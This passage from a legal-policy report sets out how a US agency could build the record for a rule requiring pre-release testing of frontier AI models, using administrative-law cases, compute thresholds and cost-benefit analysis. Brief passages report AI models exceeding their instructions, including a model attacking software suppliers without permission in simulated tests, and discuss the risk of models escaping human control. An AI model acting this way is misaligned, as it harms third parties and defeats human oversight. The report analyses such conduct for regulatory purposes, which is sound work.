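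| Danger | Can testers carry out the whole harmful act? | What has happened outside simulations | Hardest step to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes, on a simulated network | AI-assisted attacks and break-ins | That attacks will cause catastrophic damage |
| Biological misuse | No, because they would have to make a weapon | Attempts to misuse models | That a model's advice leads to a working weapon |
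| Loss of control | Only in part | Unauthorized actions during tests | That recklessness will grow into escape from human control |

Hacking is the danger an agency could prove most easily, because testers can repeat an attack many times and everyone can agree on whether it succeeded.

Testers must rely on substitutes for actual biological misuse. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its tests include chemistry and biology. Researchers can ask a model difficult laboratory questions, or compare beginners who have a model's help with beginners who have only a search engine. These comparisons need many participants. Suppose 30 of 100 people with a model complete a harmless laboratory task, compared with 20 of 100 without one. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the model might not have helped at all. A developer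 challenging a rule based on that trial would cite *Gulf South*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This is evidence that some people try to misuse models this way, but it does not establish that they would have succeeded, or that a model gave them something they could not have found elsewhere. The agency's best argument would be the one in *Ethyl*, that a grave enough harm can justify acting on a small probability, but the agency would need a statute that allows this.

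Evidence about loss of control is the hardest to assess. Anthropic's four incidents involved real harm, and AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both support a finding that models sometimes exceed their instructions in dangerous ways. But Anthropic's models were still trying to complete the exercises they had been given. The agency would have to rely much more on the judgment of experts, who disagree, to predict that a future model will resist or escape human control.

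The agency should therefore make a separate finding for each danger and say whether the evidence on hacking would justify the rule by itself. If the agency relied on all three dangers together and a court rejected the finding on loss of control, the court might send the whole rule back because it couldn't tell whether the agency would have issued the rule on the other two grounds. The agency should also match the tests to the findings. Evidence about hacking can support a requirement to test for hacking, but it cannot justify keeping a model off the market for failing a biology test.

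## Building the record and explaining the rule

An agency with good evidence can still lose in court if it does not explain how the evidence led to its rule. If laboratory tests show that some models can break into computer networks, the agency must still explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations, why it chose these tests, and why it barred release when a milder restriction might have worked. The leading case on how agencies must explain their rules concerned seat belts.

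### Airbags and automatic belts

In 1967 the Transportation Department required seat belts in new cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to devices that needed no action from passengers: airbags and automatic belts, which were attached to the door and closed around the passenger. In 1977 it ordered carmakers to install one or the other, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. Its safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

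NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict much benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion, and repealed it.

The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). Justice White reasoned that if detachable belts didn't work, the logical response was to require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. NHTSA did not discuss that option in its explanation. All nine justices agreed on this point.

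Five justices also faulted NHTSA's reasoning about seat belts. A driver must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working once someone reattaches it. NHTSA had ignored that inertia would therefore favor the use of automatic belts. It had also dismissed nondetachable belts by grouping them with an unpopular device that stopped a car from starting until people buckled up.

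The Court did defer to NHTSA on whether survey results about automatic belts applied to drivers in general. The surveys showed that people with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as people with manual belts, but the drivers surveyed were unusual buyers, and their cars had the unpopular starting lock. The Transportation Department later required the devices, phasing them in over four years from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief.

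### Four questions for the drafter

White listed four failings that normally make a rule arbitrary. Each gives the drafter of the example rule something to check.

1. The agency relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider. *Does every reason we give serve the purpose of the statute?* If the law aims to prevent catastrophic harm, the agency should not set its safety criteria to protect jobs or to help American developers compete.
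2. The agency entirely failed to consider an important part of the problem. *What would a knowledgeable critic say we left out?* The example rule restricts only release, so the agency should discuss powerful models that developers keep for their own use.
3. The explanation contradicts the evidence. *Which results in our own files point the other way?* If the agency writes that models above 10^26 operations can break into networks, it must deal with any model above the line that failed every attempt.
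4. The explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it. *Would an engineer who opposes the rule admit that a reasonable person could believe this?* No model becomes dangerous at the moment its training passes 10^26 operations. The agency can more plausibly argue that it needs a line somewhere and that this one separates most dangerous models from most harmless ones.

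An agency may act despite serious uncertainty, but White warned that it cannot just recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more. If the evidence on biological misuse comes from one small trial, the agency should explain why the public cannot wait a year for a larger one.

### Data, methods and alternatives

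Commenters can't criticize a study they have never seen. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency may not base a rule on critical data that only the agency knows. The same court applied this doctrine in 2008 to the Federal Communications Commission, which had published staff studies on radio interference with some passages blacked out. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote separately that the doctrine had little basis in the APA's text. A future Supreme Court might agree with him, but an agency would be reckless to rely on that. Some statutes, including the Clean Air Act, expressly require similar disclosure.

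For a hacking test, the agency should publish the model version, the number of runs, the time and tools allowed, whether the safeguards were on, and what counted as success. It should also disclose known errors. The published details should be enough for a developer's engineers to identify what they think is wrong with the test.

The agency must also discuss the obvious alternatives, though not every one "conceivable by the mind of man", a phrase White quoted from an earlier case. Airbags were hard to ignore because the existing rule already allowed them. For the example rule, the obvious alternatives are publishing test results, releasing a model only to vetted customers at first, and restricting only open-weight models. The agency could reject publication fairly easily, since a published warning would not stop a criminal from using the model. Limited release is harder to reject because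 it would let security teams use a new model to repair their systems before attackers got it. To reject it, the agency would need evidence that vetting fails or that models leak.

Each provision needs its own support. If the agency requires outsiders to run the tests, it needs evidence that developers' own tests miss things. Anthropic's admission that its pre-release checks had missed a serious risk would help. If the rule fails any model that breaks into a test network in more than 10% of attempts, the agency should explain why it chose that threshold rather than 1% or 50%. If developers must repeat the tests after every small update, the agency needs some evidence that small updates change what a model can do.

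### The comment that the EPA did not answer

In 2015 the EPA lowered its ozone limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion. States then had to keep their pollution from causing violations in other states. The EPA concluded that 23 states had not dealt with this adequately and wrote one plan for all of them. The plan required pollution controls up to the point where further spending would bring little improvement downwind. The EPA calculated that point on the assumption that all 23 states would take part.

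Commenters warned that some states might drop out of the plan, and that the EPA would then have to redo its analysis. The EPA responded with a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. Lawsuits soon removed 12 of the 23 states, and those 12 accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address.

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five Supreme Court justices paused an EPA air pollution plan for the challengers because the agency had never explained why the same controls would still make sense if fewer states took part. The plan's severability clause showed that the EPA knew of the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". The EPA gave a fuller explanation after oral argument, which was too late. Justice Barrett and three others dissented, partly because the EPA's method did not appear to depend on how many states took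 part. The majority answered that the government had not made this argument and could not say for certain that the results would be the same.

The Supreme Court also rejected the EPA's claim that nobody had raised the precise objection. Under the Clean Air Act, a comment need only notify the agency of the objection's substance. But the EPA did not have to analyze every possible combination of states.

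The example rule could draw a similar comment. Suppose the agency assumes that every highly capable model will wait for its tests, and a developer points out that foreign companies can post comparable models on servers abroad. If the agency replied only that the rule applies wherever US law reaches, it would repeat the EPA's mistake. It should estimate how much protection the rule still provides when some models avoid testing. It might argue, with evidence, that delaying American models by even a few months gives hospitals and banks time to fix their software.

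A good answer to a comment can be short, and the agency can answer similar comments together. If a developer objects that testers switched off its safeguards, the agency might rerun the test with the safeguards on and report the difference. It might also concede the point for models that run only on a company's own servers. Replying that "we continue to believe that testing is important" would not address the objection.

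### Acting on imperfect data

Agencies do not have to wait for perfect data. In 2017 the FCC relaxed three limits on owning several newspapers and broadcast stations in one area. It predicted that the change was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. Its data on minority ownership were crude counts from before and after similar changes in the 1990s, and it had no data at all on ownership by women. A federal appeals court told the FCC to find out more, through new research or a deeper theoretical analysis.

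The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct or commission their own studies. The FCC had acknowledged the gaps in its data and repeatedly asked for better data, but received none. Opponents had submitted two studies as evidence against the FCC's conclusion, and the FCC had considered both but interpreted them differently.

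An AI agency could build the same kind of protection into its record. Its proposal could ask developers for specific results, such as how often their safeguards failed in internal tests and how much a model's hacking ability improved during training. If nobody answered, the agency could record the request and rely on the evidence it had. A developer that had withheld its results would then have a weak basis for objecting that the record lacked them.

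*Prometheus* has limits as a precedent, however. The FCC was removing restrictions, and the missing data concerned a side effect of its decision. A court would probably be less forgiving if an AI agency banned a model's release with equally crude evidence of the main danger it wanted to prevent, especially under a statute that requires substantial evidence.

*Seven County* also helps agencies. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. Its environmental review ran to more than 3,600 pages, including appendices, but did not fully analyze the extra drilling and refining that the line might bring. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025, with three justices giving narrower reasons, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025).

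The statute required a "detailed" review. *Administrative Law's Neoclassical Turn in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (Bendisz, 2026) explains that the majority held that a court decides what "detailed" means, while the agency mostly decides whether a particular review contains enough detail. Courts also defer to agencies on scientific predictions and give them latitude to draw a "manageable line" around the indirect effects they study. Under the same approach, a judge reviewing the example rule would decide what "catastrophic harm" means and then largely defer to the agency on whether a test result shows that a model could cause it.

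This division of labor is not clear-cut. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, objects that the Court could just as easily have decided for itself what a detailed review contains. Judges can now choose how much deference to give by choosing how to classify the question. Bendisz is more sympathetic to the Court, but describes a related objection from the law professor Adrian Vermeule that the Supreme Court tried to separate law from fact and policy in 1932, yet within about a decade was deferring to the labor board on whether newsboys were "employees".

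The objection is a good one, and it would apply to the example rule. Whether a heavily fine-tuned model counts as a new model could be a question about the statute or about engineering. The agency should therefore explain why its reading of the statute is the best one and, separately, report what its tests found about how fine-tuning changes a model.

### Defending 10^26 operations

Engineers usually estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. A model of conventional design with 500 billion parameters, trained on 34 trillion tokens, takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold of 10^26.

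*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the main arguments for defining frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Regulators can measure and verify this amount, and developers can estimate it before training starts. More computation also tends to produce more capable models. When the paper appeared, around late 2024, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered models whose capabilities were still unknown. Developers have since passed that threshold, so an agency writing a rule at the end of 2026 would need a different reason for choosing it.

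The argument against a computation threshold is that computation indicates risk only indirectly, through capability, and both connections can weaken. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the rule. Better methods also make the threshold less reliable. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The total also leaves out changes after training, when better tools or more time to work on a task can make the same model more dangerous.

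The agency's best defense would be a comparison of possible thresholds. Suppose it had test results for 40 models, of which 15 had reached a dangerous level of hacking ability. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Other models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 30 | 15 of 15 | 15 |
| 10^26 operations | 15 | 12 of 15 | 3 |
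| 10^27 operations | 4 | 4 of 15 | 0 |

Based on these figures, the agency could reasonably choose either of the first two lines. The lower one would catch three additional dangerous models but would make the developers of 12 additional harmless ones wait for tests. The agency would have to explain which mistake it considered worse, and why. It would have a much weaker case if it had picked 10^26 only because other laws use that number.

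The agency would also have to explain how the rule treats the three dangerous models below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but it also lets the European Commission designate a model that used less computation but has equivalent capabilities. A similar clause in the example rule would make the threshold easier to defend, if the statute allowed it.

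The threshold also determines only which models developers must submit for testing, and the test results determine which ones they may release. A court should therefore accept a rougher fit between computation and danger than it would if crossing the threshold meant a permanent ban. The fit still matters, because a testing delay of several months is expensive.

### Other definitions of a frontier model

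Other measures have their own weaknesses:

| Basis | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | They measure what worries the agency | Nobody can run them until the model exists, and good tests are hard to design |
| Spending on training | It spares cheap projects | Computing tends to get cheaper, so a fixed sum covers less over time |
| Size of the developer | It puts the duty on companies that can afford it | A small company can release a dangerous model |

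Combining measures can help, but the effect depends on whether the rule joins them with "or" or "and." *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations *or* enough computation to match the expected performance of such a model in 2024. This would have covered efficient models as methods improved. The final version covered a model only if it passed the computation threshold *and* its training cost more than $100 million, so models would have dropped out as computing got cheaper.

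A law could also define frontier models by how unfamiliar they are. The chemicals law works this way, since a chemical counts as new until it appears on the EPA's list. A type of model would leave the category once regulators understood it well. This definition fits the worry about unknown abilities, but someone would have to decide when regulators understood a model well enough, and developers could not know that decision in advance.

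For the example rule, the most defensible definition would probably cover models above a computation threshold, plus models below it that score above a set level on capability tests. The rule could use company size to set how much of the testing a developer pays for, without exempting small companies' dangerous models from the tests.

### Who should be able to change the definition

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Operations per second eventually became useless as a measure, which left the controls ineffective for several years.

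An agency can change a threshold faster than Congress can, but only if it has the authority. In 2010 the Energy Department defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but in 2011 a court upheld the definition under *Chevron*. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that the department would be less likely to win that argument today, because Congress never expressly told it to define the term. The paper also warns that if a statute lets an agency adjust only the amount of computation, the agency may be unable to switch to a better measure when one appears.

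Congress can avoid this by letting the agency choose the measure and the number. It could also shorten the comment period for updates. Otherwise each change would go through ordinary notice and comment, and often a review by the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which typically adds several months.

The agency would be safer treating an outside index of AI capabilities as evidence and making each change to the threshold itself. Letting the threshold follow the index automatically would be quicker, but developers could object that a private group was now deciding what the law covers.

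### Evidence that ages

In *State Farm*, NHTSA's forecast that 60% of new cars would have airbags proved wrong within four years, and the Court accepted that new facts could justify a new policy. Evidence about AI goes out of date faster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider approval rules for AI models legally sound but see the constraints on agency rulemaking as the largest obstacle, because the procedure may be too slow for the technology.

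An agency can report trends across model generations as well as results for individual models, which weakens the objection that the models it tested are obsolete. A finding that each of three successive generations broke into more test networks than the one before will stay relevant longer than a finding about a single model. The agency should also repeat its tests on a sample of current models shortly before it decides.

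If the new results merely confirm the old ones, the agency can often add them to the record without another round of comments. If it needs them to support a central finding, it should reopen the comment period, perhaps for 30 days and only on the new data. It would never finish the rule if it did this for every new model, so it should name a cutoff date and explain why any later models it knows about do not change its conclusion.

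Scheduled reviews would help keep the final rule up to date. For AI, the rule might require the agency to review the threshold every year, publish new test results, and either keep or change the threshold. Congress required the FCC to review the three ownership limits at issue in *Prometheus* every four years so that they would not survive through inertia. But lawsuits blocked the FCC's changes for 17 years, and the limits stayed much as they had been in 2002.

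A benchmark can also saturate, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and it can no longer show whether a newer model is more dangerous. The two Astra models had already completed every finished run on the UK institute's hardest simulated network. If the example rule named that network as its test, every later model of similar ability would fail, and the results wouldn't show how the models differed.

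The rule should describe the ability that matters and leave the test to a schedule that the agency can update. One criterion might be that a model working without human help takes administrative control of a network with specified defenses in no more than a stated share of attempts. The agency could replace the network when it became too easy or when its solution leaked into training data. The criterion would stay the same, so developers would know what they had to achieve.

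### Confidential company data

Even if developers hand over their internal results, federal law generally forbids officials from publishing any trade secrets in them. Some results are also dangerous to publish, because a full account of a successful attack on a network would help other attackers. Yet if the agency withholds the evidence for a central finding, critics cannot respond to that evidence.

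Agencies usually compromise by publishing as much of the confidential evidence as possible in another form. The agency could combine results from several companies, describe its methods in full, and release sample questions from a biology test, leaving out the dangerous ones. It could also give the complete data to outside experts who promise confidentiality, and publish their assessments. A court can read the confidential part of the record under seal.

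Combining companies' results may not keep each company's data confidential, because the industry has so few leading developers. If only three companies supply data, each can subtract its own figures and learn a good deal about the other two. The agency should try to base its central findings on tests that it or a public institute ran, and use company data as support. The rule might then survive even if a court refused to consider the secret material.

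### A checklist for the final rule

Before publishing, the agency should be able to find the page of its record that answers each of these questions:

1. Which finding and which data support each provision?
2. Could a critic understand and challenge the data from what we published?
3. Which results go against us, and why do we still reach our conclusion?
4. What do our figures show about a lower and a higher threshold?
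5. Why did we reject each obvious alternative?
6. Where do we answer the best objection to each important assumption?
7. How old is our newest evidence, and what will happen when it is out of date?

Records often fail because of ordinary mistakes. An agency notices a problem but drafts language to avoid it instead of addressing it, as the EPA did with its clause about missing states. It rejects one option for reasons that apply to a different one, as NHTSA did with seat belts. Or it works out a good explanation only after someone has sued. An AI agency might also test only the most capable model and then write a rule that covers many others.

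## Showing that the benefits justify the costs

A developer that can't dispute the danger may still argue that the example rule's costs outweigh its benefits. No single law requires every federal rule to pass that test. A duty to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, called a cost-benefit mandate, can come from the statute behind the rule or from a presidential order. Courts directly enforce only the statutes, but an agency that fails to satisfy the White House is unlikely to get its rule published.

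### What the statute says about costs

Some statutes explicitly require agencies to weigh costs and benefits. The Consumer Product Safety Commission may issue a safety standard only if it finds that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that the standard is the least burdensome way to adequately reduce the risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and capital raising. The FTC must publish an analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives for any rule likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

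Other statutes forbid agencies to consider costs. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Trucking companies and several states argued that the EPA should also consider the cost of its standards. They said a very strict standard might close whole industries, and the resulting poverty would make people ill. In the Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), Justice Scalia accepted that this was "unquestionably true", but answered that Congress had known this and dealt with it elsewhere, for example by letting the EPA extend deadlines for essential plants. Many other sections of the Act expressly mention costs. Scalia therefore refused to read a power to consider them into modest words like "requisite", and no justice dissented.

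Congress can also weigh the costs and benefits itself. In the cotton dust case of 1981, textile companies argued that OSHA had to compare the costs of its standard with the benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that workers' health justified any cost the industry could bear, because the statute told OSHA to protect workers as far as "feasible".

Many statutes don't mention costs, and the leading case on such statutes is *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Congress had told the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA judged costs irrelevant to that finding and planned to consider them only when it set the emission limits. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was unreasonable. Scalia again wrote the opinion, this time holding that a word as broad as "appropriate" plainly includes cost.

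In the case, the comparison of costs and benefits depended heavily on which benefits the EPA counted. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, the EPA expected the rule to cost about $9.6 billion a year. Cutting mercury and the other listed pollutants would produce only $4 million to $6 million in benefits that the EPA could measure in money. But the equipment would also remove fine particles and other pollution, which raised the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The rule therefore cost at least 1,600 times its measured direct benefits, but only about a quarter of the low estimate of its total benefits. The Court did not decide whether the EPA could count the side benefits, and it did not require any particular form of analysis.

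Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the majority had focused on the wrong stage of the rulemaking. A case summary, *Michigan et al. v. EPA et al* (2016), quotes her view that the EPA could not have measured costs accurately before it knew what limits it would set. This is a good practical point and would apply to AI, because an agency deciding whether frontier models need regulation at all cannot yet know what the tests will cost. After *Michigan*, the agency should still give a rough range of costs.

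Under the invented AI clause in Section 2, the Secretary must set safety criteria at an "appropriate" level. That word would give the Secretary discretion under *Loper Bright*, but under *Michigan* it would probably also create a duty to consider costs. But the *Michigan* majority conceded, in a passage quoted by Faegre Drinker (2015), that "appropriate and necessary" does not include cost in some settings. Congress should therefore use words like those in *Whitman* if it wants to keep costs out, and should say so explicitly if it wants to let the Secretary weigh costs without requiring it.

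Two general statutes add smaller duties. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to describe how a rule would affect small businesses, and courts can enforce that requirement. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires many agencies to assess rules that would cost the private sector more than $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. A court can order an agency to prepare a missing assessment, but can't strike down the rule because the assessment is missing.

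### Review by the White House

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, is still the main presidential order on regulation. It tells agencies to issue a rule only after a reasoned determination that the benefits "justify" the costs. President Reagan's earlier order required the benefits to "outweigh" the costs. "Justify" leaves more room for benefits that can't be given a dollar value. A later order, printed in the Federal Register (2011), tells agencies to consider benefits and costs "both quantitative and qualitative".

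OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, applies the order in roughly these steps:

1. The agency lists its planned rules, and OIRA decides which are significant.
2. The agency sends OIRA a draft of each significant rule. If the rule will have an annual effect of $100 million or more, the agency must also send a full analysis of costs, benefits and reasonable alternatives.
3. OIRA shares the draft with other agencies and asks for changes. It normally has up to 90 days, which it can extend.
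4. The agency publishes the proposal, takes comments, and goes through the same review again with the final rule.

OIRA reviewed 449 rules in 2025, of which 98 were economically significant, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026). A review typically took about two and a half months, so the example rule might spend five months at OIRA over its two rounds of review.

President Biden raised the $100 million threshold to $200 million in a 2023 order, described in *Executive Order Seeks to Update Regulatory Review Process* (Edwards, 2023). President Trump revoked that order, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, and in July 2026 OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) again used $100 million.

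Two orders from early 2025 make OIRA's review harder to get through. The first, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one. It also sets a yearly limit on the total cost of each agency's new rules, and a rule's benefits do not offset the costs counted toward that limit. A rule that cost $400 million a year and saved $40 billion would use up as much of the limit as one that cost the same and saved nothing.

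The accounting also favors lasting repeals over one-time savings. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* treats a one-time saving as a yearly amount equal to 7% of it. Canceling a one-time $400 million expense would offset only $28 million a year of the example rule's cost.

An agency created to regulate AI would have no old regulations to repeal. However, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), which Clark issued as OIRA's acting head, treats a whole cabinet department as one agency. An AI office in the Commerce Department could therefore use repeals from the department's other bureaus, such as the one that regulates fishing, which could give Congress a practical reason to put the office there.

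The order exempts rules on national security, but Clark's guidance reads the exemption narrowly. National or homeland security must be the rule's main direct benefit, and OIRA must also agree that the agency has good cause to skip notice and comment. An agency that had spent two years taking comments on the example rule would have trouble arguing that it had no time for them. A deadline in the statute would be more useful, because the cost limits do not apply where the law requires otherwise, and the guidance treats a rule as required by statute only if Congress has set an explicit timeframe.

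The same order also generally bars an agency from issuing a rule that is missing from the latest Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned rules, unless the White House budget director approves it in writing. The list normally appears twice a year, but by mid-2026 the government had skipped two editions in a row, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*.

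The second order extended OIRA review to independent agencies, including the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which earlier Presidents had left out. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order became easier to enforce after *Trump v. Slaughter* let the President fire commissioners. The ruling applies to most independent agencies, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), so commissioners who want to regulate frontier models against the President's wishes now risk losing their jobs.

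OIRA's instructions for the analysis itself are in Circular A-4. The 2003 version now applies, because the White House budget office restored it in February 2025 when it revoked the 2023 version. A White House list of budget memoranda shows no later replacement through early July 2026. The two versions differ most in how they discount future costs and benefits. The 2003 circular requires agencies to use annual rates of both 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used a single rate of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A benefit of $100 in ten years is worth about $51 today at 7% and $82 at 2%.

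OIRA's analysis was still required in November 2026, when two tax specialists, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, asked for an exemption. In an excerpt from *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* posted by Speck (2026), they object that the required method ignores the main purpose of many tax and benefit rules, which is to move money from some people to others. This objection applies less to the example rule, since the method was designed to measure benefits like preventing deaths.

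These requirements bind the agency much more than they help a challenger. Both 2025 orders state that they create no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not overturn the example rule by showing that the agency had found only six regulations to repeal.

The cost-benefit analysis that OIRA requires can still weaken a rule in court, because it becomes part of the administrative record. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), a case about lead paint, the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's rule but said that when an agency chooses to rely on a cost-benefit analysis, a serious flaw in the analysis can make the rule unreasonable. An agency that cites the OIRA analysis as a reason for regulating must therefore be ready to defend its calculations.

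### The asbestos ban

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered manufacturers to phase out almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fiber that causes cancer. It acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which then required the EPA to control an "unreasonable risk" by the least burdensome means. The EPA estimated that the ban would cost between $450 million and $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, which does not look high.

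The appeals court in New Orleans examined the asbestos ban product by product in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), and the bans on some products looked much worse than the average. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The judges remarked that more Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks than the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. They also faulted the EPA for comparing a ban mainly with doing nothing. Under the statute, the EPA should have worked out the costs and benefits of options in between, such as warning labels, and shown why each was inadequate.

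The EPA had also paid too little attention to what would replace asbestos. Evidence in the record suggested that cars with other brake linings might stop less reliably, so the ban could have caused deaths on the road. An agency regulating frontier models would make a comparable mistake if it ignored what customers do while they wait. If American hospitals switched to an untested foreign model, the agency would have to count the added risk.

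After the ruling, the EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that section for decades. Congress responded in 2016 by removing the "least burdensome" requirement and splitting the decision into two steps. The EPA must now first decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. It then considers costs, benefits and alternatives, as far as practicable, when it chooses the restriction. In 2024 it used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use in the US.

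The 2016 design would suit an AI statute. It keeps disputes about lost profits out of the scientific finding, but still makes the agency compare a ban on release with milder restrictions. If Congress copied the old wording, a developer could demand a separate calculation for every milder restriction, and the agency would have to produce figures for policies nobody had tried.

### Three commissions that lost

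In 2010 the SEC required companies to include certain shareholders' board candidates in their voting materials. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The SEC had expected shareholders to use the rule often when it described the benefits, but rarely when it estimated the costs. It also suggested, without evidence, that directors might not spend company money opposing these candidates. The court thought the SEC had dismissed good studies that went against the rule and relied on weaker ones that supported it.

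An AI agency could easily be inconsistent in the same way. When estimating the lives saved, it might assume that its tests would stop many dangerous models, but when estimating the costs, it might assume that they would delay almost none. It should base both estimates on the same forecast of how many models fail.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost a similar case over a more obvious danger. About nine young children a year strangle in the cords of blinds and other window coverings. In 2022 the commission restricted the cords on custom-made products. The D.C. Circuit vacated the rule in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC* (2023), although nobody doubted that cords kill children. The court held that the commission had not given manufacturers a proper chance to comment on its accident data, had made errors in weighing costs against benefits, and had chosen an arbitrary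 date for the rule to take effect. The effective date matters for AI as well, because a rule that took effect before enough qualified testers existed would amount to a ban on every new model.

In 2025, the FTC lost a court case over a rule requiring sellers to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up, because it published a required analysis too late. If a rule's effect would reach $100 million a year, the FTC Act requires the agency to publish a preliminary version of the analysis with its proposal. The FTC initially estimated that the effect would stay below that threshold, so it left the analysis out. But the rule covered about 106,000 companies, so an average cost of about $943 each would reach the threshold. The judge who held the FTC's hearing on the proposal found that the cost would be higher than that.

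The FTC then published a full analysis with the final rule. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals held in *Custom Communications v. FTC* that this was not enough, because the public had lost its chance to comment on the alternatives while the FTC could still change the rule. The court vacated the whole rule days before its main requirements were due to take effect. An agency whose estimate comes anywhere near a legal threshold should do the larger analysis, even if it might waste some months, because leaving it out can lead a court to vacate the entire rule.

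### A break-even calculation

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the probabilities of a disaster with and without the example rule, which the agency doesn't have. The agency can instead use break-even analysis, which calculates how much the rule must reduce the risk for its benefits to equal its costs. Circular A-4 recommends this method when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where the probability of an attack is also unknown.

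The agency first needs a value for preventing a death. Economists estimate this from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to reduce their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average, so the "value of a statistical life" is $13 million. Federal agencies use slightly different figures, and the Transportation Department's was $13.2 million for 2023.

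Now suppose the example rule costs $400 million a year, and the disaster it aims to prevent would kill 10,000 people.

1. The loss from the disaster is 10,000 × $13 million, or $130 billion.
2. The rule breaks even if the reduction in yearly probability, multiplied by $130 billion, equals $400 million.
3. The necessary reduction is $400 million ÷ $130 billion, or about 0.31 percentage points.

A rule that lowered the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.69% would just pay for itself.

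If the cost falls now and the disaster would come ten years later, the agency must discount the loss. At 3% a year, a $130 billion loss in ten years is worth about $97 billion today, and the necessary reduction in the disaster's probability rises to 0.41 percentage points. At 7%, the loss is worth about $66 billion and the necessary reduction is 0.61 points. At the 2% rate in the revoked 2023 circular, the reduction would have been about 0.38 points.

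The table shows the reduction in yearly probability, in percentage points, that the rule would need for disasters of different sizes.

| Deaths | Value of the loss | Harm now | Harm in ten years, at 3% | Harm in ten years, at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.3 billion | 31 | 41 | 61 |
| 1,000 | $13 billion | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
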